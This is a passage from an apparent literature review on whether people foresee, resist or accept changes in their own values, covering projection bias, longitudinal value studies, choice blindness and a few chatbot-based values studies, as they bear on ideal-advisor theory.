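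An experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, which Loewenstein and colleagues describe, shows the pattern. Office workers chose a snack to receive a week later. Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when people tend to be hungry, and the experimenters varied the delivery time in the same way. The table shows how many picked an unhealthy snack such as a chocolate bar over fruit.

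| | Will be hungry when it arrives | Will be full when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 42% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

If workers whose state would be the same a week later chose what people in that state really want, then 78 percent of people want the unhealthy snack when hungry and 26 percent want it when full. Hungry workers who would be full when the snack arrived chose it 42 percent of the time, so they adjusted in the right direction but stopped about 30 percent short of the full change. Full workers who would later be hungry stopped about 40 percent short. These figures are only a rough guide to α, since the model concerns enjoyment rather than percentages of people.

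Loewenstein and colleagues find signs of the same bias in slower changes. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is perfect health, people who have never had dialysis predict that life on it would rate 0.39, while dialysis patients rate their own lives at 0.56. Healthy people apparently underestimate how far they would adapt. Getting them to think more carefully about adaptation can bring their predictions closer to patients' ratings.

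The bias can also make people expect too much change overall. In one comparison that Loewenstein and colleagues cite, people thought that coming events would affect their well-being over the next decade more than other people said similar events had affected theirs over the past decade. This is the reverse of the end of history pattern, but the same bias could explain it. If people underestimate how much they will adapt to new circumstances, they will overestimate how much those circumstances will affect their happiness.

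In Ellenberg's criticism, a person knows roughly how far her values will move but not in which direction, so predicting no change is the best she can do. A person with projection bias knows the direction but misjudges the distance, so her prediction is wrong. Telling the two apart would require cases where people agree on the direction of a change in values, such as a growing concern for security with age, and a measure of how far their values actually move. The surveys of remembered change lack that measure. The best evidence for projection bias comes from studies of snacks, coffee mugs and illness, and it may not apply to values such as a commitment to honesty.

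If the bias does extend to values, it would affect any attempt to imagine extrapolated ones. A person asked what A+ would want for her would tend to describe something between A+'s real wishes and her own present ones. She might feel comfortable with the values she described, but they would not be the ones that are good for her according to ideal-advisor theory.

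## Studies that follow the same people over time

The surveys behind the end of history illusion could not show who was wrong, because nobody measured how much the predictors later changed. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) measured this in two groups of college students, though over periods much shorter than ten years.

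### Predicted, actual and remembered change

In Study 1, 155 students from across the United States answered questions in December 2013 and again a year later. In Study 2, 203 students answered in May 2016, just before graduating, and again in September. The researchers hoped that an event as big as graduation would make up for the shorter wait. Both times, the students rated their current personality and values. The first time, they also predicted their later ratings, and the second time, they tried to recall their earlier ones.

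Both groups rated the ten Schwartz values on a nine-point scale and rated five personality traits, such as conscientiousness and emotional stability, on sliders from 0 to 100. Study 2 added a ten-item personality questionnaire and a quiz of ten factual questions. The quiz was one measure of real change that did not depend on the students' opinions of themselves.

The table shows results averaged over all six measures. Each number is a Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. A negative number means the first quantity named in the row was smaller than the second.

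| Comparison | Absolute change | Net improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted against actual | −0.72 | 0.22 |
| Remembered against actual | −0.51 | −0.03 |
| Predicted against remembered | −0.18 | 0.30 |

The students predicted and remembered far less absolute change than their ratings showed, but they predicted more improvement than took place. Their memories of improvement were about right on average, although the results varied considerably between measures.

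The personality ratings from Study 1 show how the same people can expect both too little change and too much improvement. Molouki and colleagues separated the students whose ratings had fallen overall from those whose ratings had risen. The last row of the table combines the two groups.

| Students | Number | Predicted change | Actual change | Prediction minus actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decliners | 78 | +3.62 | −12.25 | +15.87 |
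| Improvers | 77 | +7.73 | +13.07 | −5.34 |
| Everyone | 155 | +5.66 | +0.33 | +5.33 |

Both groups underestimated how much they would change. The decliners expected to gain a few points but lost about twelve, and the improvers gained more than they expected. The losses and gains nearly cancelled out, so the students as a group hardly improved, although they had expected to gain almost six points.

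Molouki and colleagues conclude that people underestimate change mainly because they neglect the possibility of getting worse. On all six measures, they found that people who got worse made larger errors than people who improved. On the nine-point scale for values, the difference was about half a point in Study 1 and a quarter of a point in Study 2.

### Best guesses, noise and sorting

Ellenberg's criticism of the earlier surveys also applies to the absolute measure in studies that follow the same people. If the students in Study 1 had all predicted no change instead of being optimistic, they would have been almost exactly right as a group, since the average change was a third of a point. But they would have scored worse on the absolute measure, with the decliners underestimating their change by 12.25 points instead of 8.63 and the improvers by 13.07 instead of 5.34. The absolute measure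 is therefore a poor guide to how well people foresee their future, because correcting a mistake can worsen their score.

Noise makes the problem worse. As in the earlier check against real personality change, only the figure for actual change comes from comparing ratings made in two sittings, so random differences between sittings inflate only that figure. Molouki and colleagues measured these differences by giving the personality questionnaires to 215 other people twice, two weeks apart. The two sets of answers correlated at 0.795 for the five sliders and 0.923 for the ten-item questionnaire. If ratings follow a bell curve, people's two answers would differ on average by about half a standard deviation on the sliders and a third on the questionnaire, even though hardly anyone's personality changes in two weeks.

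The students underestimated absolute change on every measure except the ten-item questionnaire, which was also the more reliable of the two personality measures. One exception is weak evidence, especially since the two measures also differ in wording and scale, but we would expect this one if noise were inflating the gaps on the other measures. Predicted and remembered change, which both come from a single sitting, differed by only 0.18, and both fell well short of actual change, which also suggests noise. Some of the shortfall may be real, but the −0.72 is probably a large overestimate.

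The comparison between decliners and improvers is also misleading, because it groups people by how things turned out. If a hundred students each had an even chance of gaining or losing 12 points over a year, knew this, and sensibly predicted no change, those who lost points would later seem to have been too optimistic, and those who gained points too pessimistic. If they had all predicted a 5-point gain instead, the decliners would have been off by 17 points and the improvers by 7, even though both groups had been equally optimistic.

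In the real data, the decliners had predicted smaller gains than the improvers, so they may have partly anticipated their decline. Noise also affects who counts as a decliner. A student who first answered on an unusually good day would probably give lower ratings a year later and be placed in that group, and her prediction would look too high partly because it started from an inflated rating. So the figures do not show that people who are about to get worse are especially bad at foreseeing it.

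### Expecting to improve

The overprediction of improvement is smaller than the other effects but harder to dismiss as a statistical artifact. The average counts increases as positive and decreases as negative, so errors from uncertainty and random noise should largely cancel across the group. It also includes all the students, without sorting them by outcome. Yet in Study 1 the average predicted gain in personality was more than five points too high.

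Other explanations are still possible. A whole group can have an unlucky year, and the months after graduation may be a discouraging time to rate one's emotional stability. The standards people use to rate themselves can also shift. A student who starts her first full-time job may become more conscientious but rate herself no higher, because she now compares herself with conscientious colleagues.

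In most of their analysis, Molouki and colleagues counted any higher rating as an improvement. They based this on a survey of 100 other people, who on average said they would be pleased by an increase in each of the five traits and in nine of the ten values (all except conformity). This seems reasonable for a trait such as agreeableness, but it works less well for values, because the researchers averaged the changes across all of them. A person who rates every value one point higher counts as having improved by a point, even though her priorities haven't changed. If she instead rates power two points lower and benevolence two points higher, her average stays the same and she counts as not having improved, although many people would think she had become a better person.

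On this measure, expecting one's values to improve mostly means expecting to care more about everything. The students in Study 2 also said whether they themselves would consider each change an improvement or a decline. Using their answers didn't change the overall pattern, which is somewhat reassuring, but the evidence that people expect better priorities is weaker than the evidence that they expect better personalities.

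People seem to expect their happiness to improve as well. *Why We Believe the Future Will Feel Better* (Urban, 2025) summarizes four experiments in Norway and the United States. Participants predicted more happiness and meaning in their future than they recalled from their past. They were similarly hopeful for their friends but not for their enemies. The experiments compared predictions with memories, so the results can't show that the participants were wrong about the future.

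Molouki and colleagues suggest that people expect to improve partly because they believe in a fundamentally good self that emerges over time. This would connect the prediction studies with the good-true-self effect, but the researchers did not ask the students about true selves. The exception for enemies fits wishful thinking better, since someone who believed everybody was good deep down should have some hope for enemies too. But happiness is different from goodness, and people may well think an enemy could become good and still be miserable.

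### The dispute over life satisfaction

The same difference between absolute and directional change divided two groups of researchers analyzing the same data. Harris and Busseri (2019), in *Is there an ‘end of history illusion’ for life satisfaction?*, used a survey that had questioned American adults three times, about nine years apart. Each time, people rated their current lives, their lives ten years earlier, and the lives they expected to have ten years later, from 0 (the worst life possible) to 10 (the best). The analysis covered 2,390 people, whose average age at the second survey was 55.

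At that second survey, they rated their present lives at 7.98 and expected 8.20 in ten years. Nine years later, they rated their lives at 7.94. Adults under 60 tended to expect too much improvement, while those over 60 tended to expect too much decline. When Harris and Busseri ignored the direction of change, they found that 38 percent of people had predicted the amount correctly, 26 percent too much and 36 percent too little. They concluded that the end of history illusion does not describe most people.

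Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, replied that an average can stay the same while everyone in the group changes, just as the average height of the elevators in a skyscraper hardly changes while each elevator goes up and down. They illustrated this with three imaginary people. The numbers below are another example.

| | Now | Prediction for ten years' time | Ten years later | Predicted change | Actual change |
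|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 7 | 9 | +2 | +4 |
| Ben | 5 | 6 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
| Carla | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 | −2 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 0 |

Each of these people moved at least twice as far as he or she had predicted. The averages suggest instead that they expected too much change, because they predicted a gain of one point and on average stayed where they were. When Quoidbach and colleagues compared each person's predicted and actual change across all three surveys, they found that people had underestimated the change in their satisfaction by 0.15 points. The gap was clearest between the early forties and the early seventies. People over 75 seemed to expect too much change, but there were few of them.

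In their rejoinder, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'*, Busseri and Harris (2020) pointed out that the original paper had looked at individuals as well as averages, so this could not explain the disagreement. They thought the explanation was whether the analysis took account of the direction of change. When they ignored direction, they too found that people had changed more (0.97 points) than they predicted (0.82 points). When they included it, they found that people had expected 0.26 points too much improvement. They argued that direction matters, and Ben's case shows why. On the absolute measure he expected one point too little change, which sounds like a belief that life will stay the same, but he actually expected his life to get better and it got worse.

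They also objected that a small difference between averages shows little about how many people were wrong. Everyone answered in whole numbers, so any error was at least one point, and only about a third of people expected too little change. This is correct, but among those who got the amount wrong, more expected too little change than too much, and each side has described the same figures in the way that suits its conclusion.

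The absolute gap is weak evidence for an illusion. Ellenberg's criticism applies to it, and it is noisy because it relies on a single question. Both problems should make people seem to expect too little change, so it is surprising that the gap is only 0.15 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

In the paper by Harris and Busseri, people's life satisfaction at the second survey correlated at 0.52 with their satisfaction nine years later, but their predictions correlated with it at only 0.36. A researcher guessing who would be satisfied in nine years would have done better to assume that everyone would stay the same than to use people's own forecasts. Predicting more change would not necessarily have made these people more accurate. The result may not carry over to values, since someone who loses a job or a spouse can become much less satisfied with life without changing what they value.

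### How much values move

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, show how much people's values change, although the main ones do not collect predictions of that change. They measure change in three ways that are easy to confuse. Rank-order stability is high if the people who care more about security than their neighbors still do years later. Mean change is a shift in the group's average. Individual change is a change in how one person ranks their own values. If everyone in a town came to rate security a point higher, the mean would rise but the rank order would stay the same. If half the town went up a point and half went down a point, the mean would stay the same but rank-order stability would fall.

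*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a review of 25 adult samples, reports moderate to high rank-order stability in values, even when people go through potentially life-changing events. For *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016) surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Correlations between successive surveys averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. Teenagers' values were less stable in *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence*, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.56 over three years.

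*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) covers the longest period of these studies, with seven surveys of 1,599 people in the Netherlands between 2008 and 2020. Correlations between earlier and later value scores averaged 0.53 after one year and 0.44 after twelve, so most of the drop from a perfect correlation of 1 had happened within a year. If real changes in values caused most of the instability, the correlation should have started near 1 and fallen steadily. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites earlier research with a similar pattern, in which correlations averaged 0.75 after only six weeks and 0.56 after one to two years.

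Much of the apparent movement must therefore be noise or passing mood. If hardly anyone's values really changed in the first year, we can estimate the twelve-year correlation without the noise by dividing 0.44 by 0.53. This gives 0.83, which would mean that values are quite stable. If some people's values did change in that first year, the true correlation is lower.

On average, younger adults' values change most. In the Dutch study, the youngest generation, who were about 21 at the start, came to care more about benevolence, universalism (concern for all people and for nature), self-direction and security, and less about stimulation and power. The largest shift was in stimulation, which fell by about 0.05 points a year compared with the oldest generation, or roughly 0.6 points over the twelve years. Hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change reliably in any generation. The study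 included only people who answered all seven surveys, which excluded three quarters of the original panel. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu reanalyzed the panel with 10,860 people, including many who had left early, and also found that values keep changing in adulthood and change more among the young.

*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed two German groups, peace activists for 18 years and a general population sample for 26. All values changed up to about age 40. With age, people cared more about others and about tradition and security, and less about success and power. The young adults in the study by Vecchione and colleagues also came to care less about achievement, but more about power. The review of 25 samples found that changes were small and rarely went in the direction theory predicted. So a 25-year-old who can't predict which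 way her values will change doesn't necessarily lack self-knowledge, since researchers often can't predict it either.

Average ratings can also shift without any change in priorities. Milfont, Milojev and Sibley (2016), in *Values Stability and Change in Adulthood*, followed 3,962 New Zealanders for three years and found that their value priorities were highly stable, except for conservation values (tradition, conformity and security) among women. According to Smallenbroek and Stanciu, however, the participants' ratings of all four broad groups of Schwartz values fell. People can't give everything a lower priority, so they may have just used lower numbers the second time. Leijen and colleagues describe the same study as finding increases in two of the four groups, so the decline is uncertain. If ratings do tend to fall, some of the students who expected their values to "improve" may have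 seemed wrong only because they rated everything lower on the second questionnaire. The Dutch researchers avoided this problem by subtracting each person's average rating from that person's rating of each value.

Leijen and colleagues correlated the order of each person's values in 2008 with the order in 2020 to see how far that person's priorities had shifted.

| Generation | People | Rank-order stability over 12 years | Stability of a person's own ordering (mean) | Stability of a person's own ordering (median) |
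|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born 1925–1945 | 285 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Born 1946–1964 | 865 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Born 1965–1979 | 343 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Born 1980–1992 | 106 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

Half of all participants scored 0.70 or more, but a quarter scored below 0.47, and a few had nearly reversed the order of their priorities. Some people's priorities seem to change a lot even when the average barely changes, although noise will also have exaggerated this. The youngest group's priorities were the least stable, and the students who predicted their own change were about the same age, so their results may overstate how much change older people have to foresee.

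These correlations also overstate people's stability in one respect. Most people put benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, so even two strangers' lists will tend to agree. In the study of teenagers, the correlation was 0.66 for the whole ordering but only 0.45 for the distinctive part, which is how one person's priorities differ from the usual ones. The distinctive part matters more for deciding whether a later set of values still looks like a particular person's own.

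The values people care about most seem to last longest. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, asked 2,875 Australians to choose the most and least important value from sets of five, and again two years later. *Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* recommends this method because it gives more consistent answers. Values tended to be more stable the more important people considered them, whereas strong personality traits were no more stable than weak ones. People may just answer more consistently about things they feel strongly about. But if the result reflects real stability, ordinary life mostly changes the values people care less about, and these studies offer few examples of people losing the values they care about most.

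## How people respond to changes in their own values

Panel studies measure how much people's values change, but not what people think of the change. Some researchers have come closer to asking this by describing a possible change and asking people whether they wanted it. Others altered people's attitudes, or waited for them to change over time, and asked about them afterwards. People often resist a change they can foresee, but once their attitudes have changed, they readily believe they always held the new ones. Even so, studies of what happens after a change provide little evidence that people would come to accept their extrapolated values once they had them.

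### Pills that would make people kinder

In four studies, Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (*Preferences for psychological enhancements*, 2008) asked young, healthy people whether they would take drugs to improve their own social, emotional and cognitive traits. The researchers also asked people to rate how fundamental each of 19 traits is to personal identity. According to Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008), people rated reflexes, rote memory and wakefulness as the least fundamental, and self-confidence, empathy and kindness as the most. People were most reluctant to take pills for the highly fundamental traits, and they most often cited concerns about authenticity.

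People's reluctance to take a pill that would make them kinder fits poorly with the idea that they believe in a good true self. If they think they are good deep down, becoming kinder should seem to them to bring them closer to who they really are. Perhaps they thought they were kind enough already. They may also have objected to the pill rather than the kindness, since a drug gives a person no reason to be kind. People might be less reluctant to change through learning and reflection, which give them reasons.

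The researchers also tested advertising taglines that presented a drug as either enhancing or enabling the fundamental self. The enabling taglines made people more interested in improving a fundamental trait and eliminated their preference for improving less fundamental ones. So the reluctance depends partly on whether people think a change adds something foreign or releases something already there. That fits the good-true-self effect better. But the taglines gave no new information about what the drug would do. If a few words of advertising can make a change look like one's own, then a person who welcomes an extrapolated value as "what I really wanted all along" may just be responding to the description.

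Riis and colleagues also found that people who thought an enhancement was morally acceptable were much more likely to want it legalized, but no more willing to take it. This suggests that people can approve of a change in general without wanting it for themselves.

### How much people want to be more moral

Many people want to change their personality. *The Psychologist* mentions a 2016 study in which 78 percent of people wanted more of at least one of five broad traits, such as extraversion or conscientiousness. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) looked at whether people also want to change their moral character. They had 800 people rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one. Another 958 people, who knew the first group well, rated them on the same traits and said how much they wanted each trait to change.

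Both groups wanted less change in honesty, compassion and fairness than in less morally relevant traits, such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for people's current ratings on each trait, which suggests the reason is not simply that most people already consider themselves honest and see little room for improvement.

People generally wanted to improve most on the traits where they rated themselves worst, but this link was weaker for moral traits. For example, someone who admits to being unfair is less likely to want to change that than someone who admits to being anxious. This is the closest the research comes to the case of the blunt woman who lacks empathy and does not care that her better-informed self would want her to be gentler. It gives some support to Rosati's prediction that people like her would be indifferent.

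Still, people may welcome a change they only weakly want. Someone who is bothered by anxiety every day may put calm ahead of compassion and still be glad to become more compassionate. Selfishness also can't explain the whole pattern, because the friends and relatives, who would benefit from living with someone more honest, wanted even less change than the people themselves did.

In a review of research on moral improvement, Leach and Iyer suggest that two other motives can overpower the desire to improve. People like to see themselves as consistent and to think well of themselves, but planning to become more moral implies that they currently fall short. This explains people's views of themselves better than their friends' views of them, although friends may also want to keep a flattering view. If Leach and Iyer are right, people may resist an extrapolated value partly because of what it implies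 about their present values, even if they have nothing against the new one.

When asked, people can name moral improvements they would like to make. Sun, Wilt, Meindl and colleagues (2023) had 1,818 people across two studies each describe one change that would make them more moral. PsyPost's *New study provides insights on people's motivations to be moral* (2023) reports that participants felt more motivated to make changes that would benefit themselves and, to a lesser extent, others. A defender of ideal-advisor theory could find some support here, because the result suggests that the blunt woman might come to value gentleness for the sake of friendlier evenings. But the participants chose the changes themselves, so they naturally chose ones that already made sense to them. They were also describing aspirations, and may not have been trying to change.

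### Authentic selves and rational selves

People may have different expectations of their "authentic" self and their "rational" self. In *Following one's true self and the sacredness of cultural values* (2018), Kim, Christy and colleagues asked people how much they would have to be paid to do things such as kicking a dog in the head, on a scale from 1 (they would do it for free) to 8 (they would not do it for any amount). Participants answered each item several times under different instructions, such as imagining that they were trying to be authentic or that they were thinking rationally. In the last study, participants answered for a typical person instead of themselves.

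| Who the answers were about | People recruited | Being authentic | Thinking rationally | Other instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oneself | 192 students | 6.17 | 5.91 | none |
| Oneself | 167 students | 6.54 | 6.33 | Trusting one's gut: 6.46 |
| Oneself | 220 adults | 5.93 | not asked | Answering realistically: 5.76 |
| A typical person | 244 students | 6.13 | 5.70 | Ordinary circumstances: 5.45 |

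People thought they would be hardest to bribe when they were being authentic. Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that people believe their true selves are good. The result for a typical person suggests that vanity is not the whole explanation.

Idealizing processes usually include better reasoning, yet participants expected to hold out for slightly less money when thinking rationally than when being authentic. In the last study, however, they expected a typical person to be harder to bribe when thinking rationally than in ordinary circumstances, so they did not necessarily think that reasoning corrupts people. "Thinking rationally" may also have suggested weighing the cash against the harm, which is much narrower than what Railton has in mind. But if people imagine an idealized reasoner this way, they may suspect that their extrapolated values would be colder than those of their true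 selves, even before they know what the extrapolated values are.

The differences are small, however, and may depend on the method. They disappeared in two further experiments in which each participant received only one instruction. When people answer the same question twice under different labels, they may guess that the researchers expect different answers. Kim and colleagues think this could have exaggerated the effect but not created it, and they point out that the effect remains when they combine all eight of their studies. Alternatively, people may see a difference between their authentic and rational selves only when they have to compare them.

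### Judging whether someone has become wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) came closer than anyone else to asking people about improved versions of their own values. They wanted to turn many people's values into a guide for training language models, and tested their method on 500 Americans chosen to match the country in age, sex and political affiliation.

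Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose 10-year-old refused to do his homework, and someone who wanted to know what weapons the January 6 rioters had used. A chatbot then interviewed the participant about what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If a participant replied with a slogan, the chatbot might ask about a choice they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. The chatbot used the replies to write a "values card", a short list of things that a person attends to when choosing and cares about for their own sake. The interview produced a card for 97 percent of participants.

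The language model GPT-4 then wrote stories in which an imaginary person moved from one participant's value to another's. In a story based on the homework question, someone who wants to inspire discipline realizes that discipline was meant to lead to achievement and personal growth, and that curiosity can be a better way to reach both. Each participant read three such stories and said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers recorded the second value as wiser than the first in that context. The resulting "moral graph" connected 85 values with 100 of these judgments, which contradicted one another in only one small loop.

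Afterwards, the researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise. According to the main text, 89 percent agreed that their value was in a fair position. An appendix gives the same figure for a stronger claim, that 89 percent of those with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one over their own. These findings are very different, because a person can accept the result of a fair vote and still prefer the losing side. The appendix takes its figure from the main text, so the weaker claim is safer to rely on.

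Even the stronger version would not show that people endorse their extrapolated values. The wiser values came from interviews with other participants, and nobody tried to work out what a particular person would value after learning more. In the stories, participants judged whether imaginary people had become wiser, which leaves open whether they would see the new value as their own. The values also concerned how a chatbot should advise strangers, and people may change their minds more easily about that than about how to live their own lives.

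The method also left out the changes that seem most likely to alienate people. Klingefjord and colleagues count a value as wiser only if it clarifies what was important about the old one or balances it against something else that matters. They tried to exclude "shifts in focus", in which a person decides that something fundamentally different is important. For example, participants did not rank igniting a child's curiosity against fostering a healthy family environment, because both seemed important in their own way. But an idealizing process might well shift a person's focus, and premise 3 of the alienation objection is about such shifts.

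Another problem is that GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. The researchers acknowledge they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. It would help to know how many participants would also have approved of an equally persuasive story in which someone gave up curiosity for discipline.

One interview shows how hard it can be to tell whether a person really accepts a description of her values. A participant began by saying the girl would be committing murder if she had an abortion. The chatbot eventually offered her a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She liked it for Christians but objected that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card reflected only her personal values and would not guide ChatGPT's conversations with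 everyone, although the project was meant to build a shared guide. She still said no. When it asked her to consider only her own conversations with ChatGPT, she answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked her for submitting her value.

Klingefjord and colleagues offer their method as an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition, which they think treats people as black boxes whose wishes an AI must guess. They prefer to record values that people can inspect, and they hope a far more capable AI could one day add further steps to the graph for people to check. Railton similarly suggests that a large change may break down into a series of small ones. But a person who approves of every step might still find the last value strange when she compares it directly with her own.

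### Newer work with chatbots

In a later paper from the same group, *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) distinguish value changes that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by pressure or manipulation. They suggest that a new value is an improvement if it corrects an error or omission in the old one, or if it explains when each of two conflicting values should come first. For instance, respect for the listener might explain when to be honest and when to be tactful. The blunt woman could perhaps accept gentleness on these terms, since respect would still leave room for her frankness. The proposal gives researchers criteria to look for, but Edelman and colleagues describe this way of modeling values as "still mostly theoretical".

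Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, showed 20 people in their twenties two charts of their present values. The participants had chatted with an AI companion for about a month and filled in a standard questionnaire on Schwartz values. One chart showed their own answers, and the other showed the answers a language model predicted from their chats. When participants compared the charts without knowing which was which, 15 thought their own answers represented them better and 5 preferred the AI's version.

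The disagreements over single answers are more revealing. One man had given 5 out of 6 to the importance of his country's security. The AI gave it 2, saying he didn't really think about it. "Wait, this one is really true," he said. But the subject had never come up in the chats, and Yun and colleagues think that the fluent explanation led him to doubt his own view. Another participant had rated caring for nature at 6 and refused to accept the AI's 2. A third had rated it at 5 but thought the AI's 2 was fair, because she cared about nature without doing much for it. Her reaction could be a real gain in self-knowledge, while the first man's looks more like deference to a confident-sounding AI, but the two are difficult to tell apart from the outside.

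Conversations with a chatbot may also affect the values that people report. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), participants had brief conversations with one of three commercial language models. While using the models, they gave higher priority to openness to change and to their own success and enjoyment, and lower priority to tradition, security and the welfare of others. The shift was in the same direction for all three models and had receded by the next task. The values that people approve during an interview with a chatbot may therefore differ slightly from those they would approve the next day.

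### Remembering one's former views

A person whose values have changed can compare them with her old values only if she remembers the old ones. *The Perception of Consistency in Attitudes* (Goethals and Reckman, 1973) tested this kind of memory in high school students. The students first gave their opinions on social issues, including busing, the policy of transporting children to other schools to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, students who agreed with each other about busing met in small groups with someone secretly working with the researchers, who argued against their position. The arguments changed the opinions of both supporters and opponents of busing.

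The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers, and warned that they would check. Students who had not discussed busing remembered their answers well. Those who had discussed it recalled views much closer to their new ones, and the original supporters of busing recalled having been, on average, more against it than for it. They did not report that the discussion had changed their minds.

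Markus (1986), in *Stability and Change in Political Attitudes*, found something similar over a much longer period. He used a survey of American high school seniors and their parents, who were interviewed in 1965, 1973 and 1982. In 1982 they tried to recall what they had said in 1973 about issues such as the rights of people accused of crimes. On most issues, their recollections were closer to their current views than to the views they had expressed in 1973. Nobody was trying to persuade them, so the bias can occur without the pressure of a group discussion.

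In *Poor Metacognitive Awareness of Belief Change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) had people read a one-sided text about whether spanking is an effective way to discipline children. People were more likely to change their beliefs if the text contradicted them, and they tended to remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they had been.

Wilson and Ross (2001), in *From Chump to Champ*, propose a different bias, in which people criticize their former selves to feel good about their present ones. In one of their studies, students rated themselves early in a term and again later. Their ratings did not improve, but the students remembered having been worse than they had said at the time, so they believed they had improved. The woman in the abortion interview may be another example. She recalled a time in college when she thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion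 because she was "more concerned about myself", and said that she had since "matured in my faith". She may be right, but most people who look back on a change in their values will be tempted to describe it as an improvement, whichever way they changed.

The evidence for this second bias is more mixed. The students whom Molouki and colleagues followed remembered about as much improvement as their ratings had shown, although they had expected to improve more than they did. People may disparage their former selves only in some circumstances, such as when they expected to improve or when the past self seems far away.

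One bias makes the past look like the present and the other makes it look worse, but they probably apply to different things. People tend to assume that their opinions are stable and that their skills and character improve with age, so they fill gaps in their memory to match. Both biases make it easier for people to be content with their current values.

### Defending answers one never gave

In studies of choice blindness, researchers secretly swap a person's answer for a different one and see whether the person notices. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) gave 160 people in Sweden a trick questionnaire. Participants rated how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, for example that the government should be allowed to monitor email and internet traffic to fight crime and terrorism. When they turned the page, a strip of paper carrying some of the statements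 stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed new statements with the opposite meaning. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had agreed with surveillance now seemed to have opposed it. The researchers then asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

Sixty-nine percent of these participants accepted at least one of two reversed statements, and just over half argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. People noticed the change more often when they had answered strongly, but they missed about a third of the reversals even when they had marked the end of the scale.

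Some participants may have noticed and said nothing, out of politeness or embarrassment. Others may have assumed that they had misread the statement the first time. Strandberg and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* by asking people about the same issues again. In a first experiment with 140 people, participants corrected only about half of the altered answers. Their later ratings moved toward the false answers, and the shift persisted a week later. It was considerably larger among participants who had also explained the false answers than among those who had only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. Politeness can explain why someone goes along with a false answer at the time, but it doesn't explain the answers a week later well. People seem to learn what they think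 partly by listening to the reasons they give.

The effects on voting are less certain. In an experiment by the Swedish group during an election campaign, participants noticed no more than 22 percent of the altered answers, and nearly half were then willing to consider switching between the left-wing and right-wing coalitions. Rieznik and colleagues (2017), in *A Massive Experiment on Choice Blindness in Political Decisions*, used the method in Argentina and found no change in voting intentions. Their participants were less confident in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration, so people who defend the opposite of their original attitude apparently keep some trace of it.

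Researchers have since applied the method to people's judgments of text. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 online participants compared pairs of responses and explained their preferences in writing. On some trials, the researchers presented the rejected response as the one the participant had chosen. A preference between two texts is much less personal than an opinion on surveillance, so this design is less useful for studying whether people regard their values as their own.

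### Why people accept afterwards what they resist beforehand

No study has asked the same people about the same change before and after it. The young adults who turned down pills were considering traits close to their identity, while the Swedes given the trick questionnaire were defending opinions on public affairs. The two groups may have responded differently because people guard kindness more closely than their views on surveillance.

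Even if the changes had been the same, the two reactions would be consistent. A person who turns down a pill knows that it would change her. The students who changed their minds about busing thought they had held their new opinion all along, and the people with the altered questionnaires thought they were looking at their own answers, so neither group compared an old value with a new one and decided to keep the new one. The alienation objection concerns someone who can see the difference between her values and her extrapolated ones, and the studies of memory and choice blindness provide almost no evidence about how such a person would react.

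The advertising experiment suggests that the same process may affect how people judge a change before and after it happens. People become more accepting when a drug is called "enabling" and when a false answer is attributed to them. Both the label and the attribution present something new as already theirs. People's reluctance before a change is therefore not entirely reliable either, since a different tagline can reduce it.

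People's acceptance of a new value after the change is also weak evidence that the value is good. The arguments about busing moved students in both directions, and the Swedish researchers could reverse people's answers whichever side they had taken. If people will defend a view and its opposite equally well, their defense is not evidence that they would have reached the view by reflection. A person who accepted her extrapolated values might have accepted worse ones just as readily. Whether her acceptance would give those values any authority over her is a separate question.

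People do notice some changes to their values, however. They corrected about half of the altered answers in the 2018 experiments, and in the 2012 study they were better at spotting changes to views they held strongly. A person would probably notice if her extrapolated values departed from her deepest commitments. And if someone described those values to her in advance, she would know she was being asked to change, as the people who were offered the pills did.

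## What the findings imply for the alienation objection

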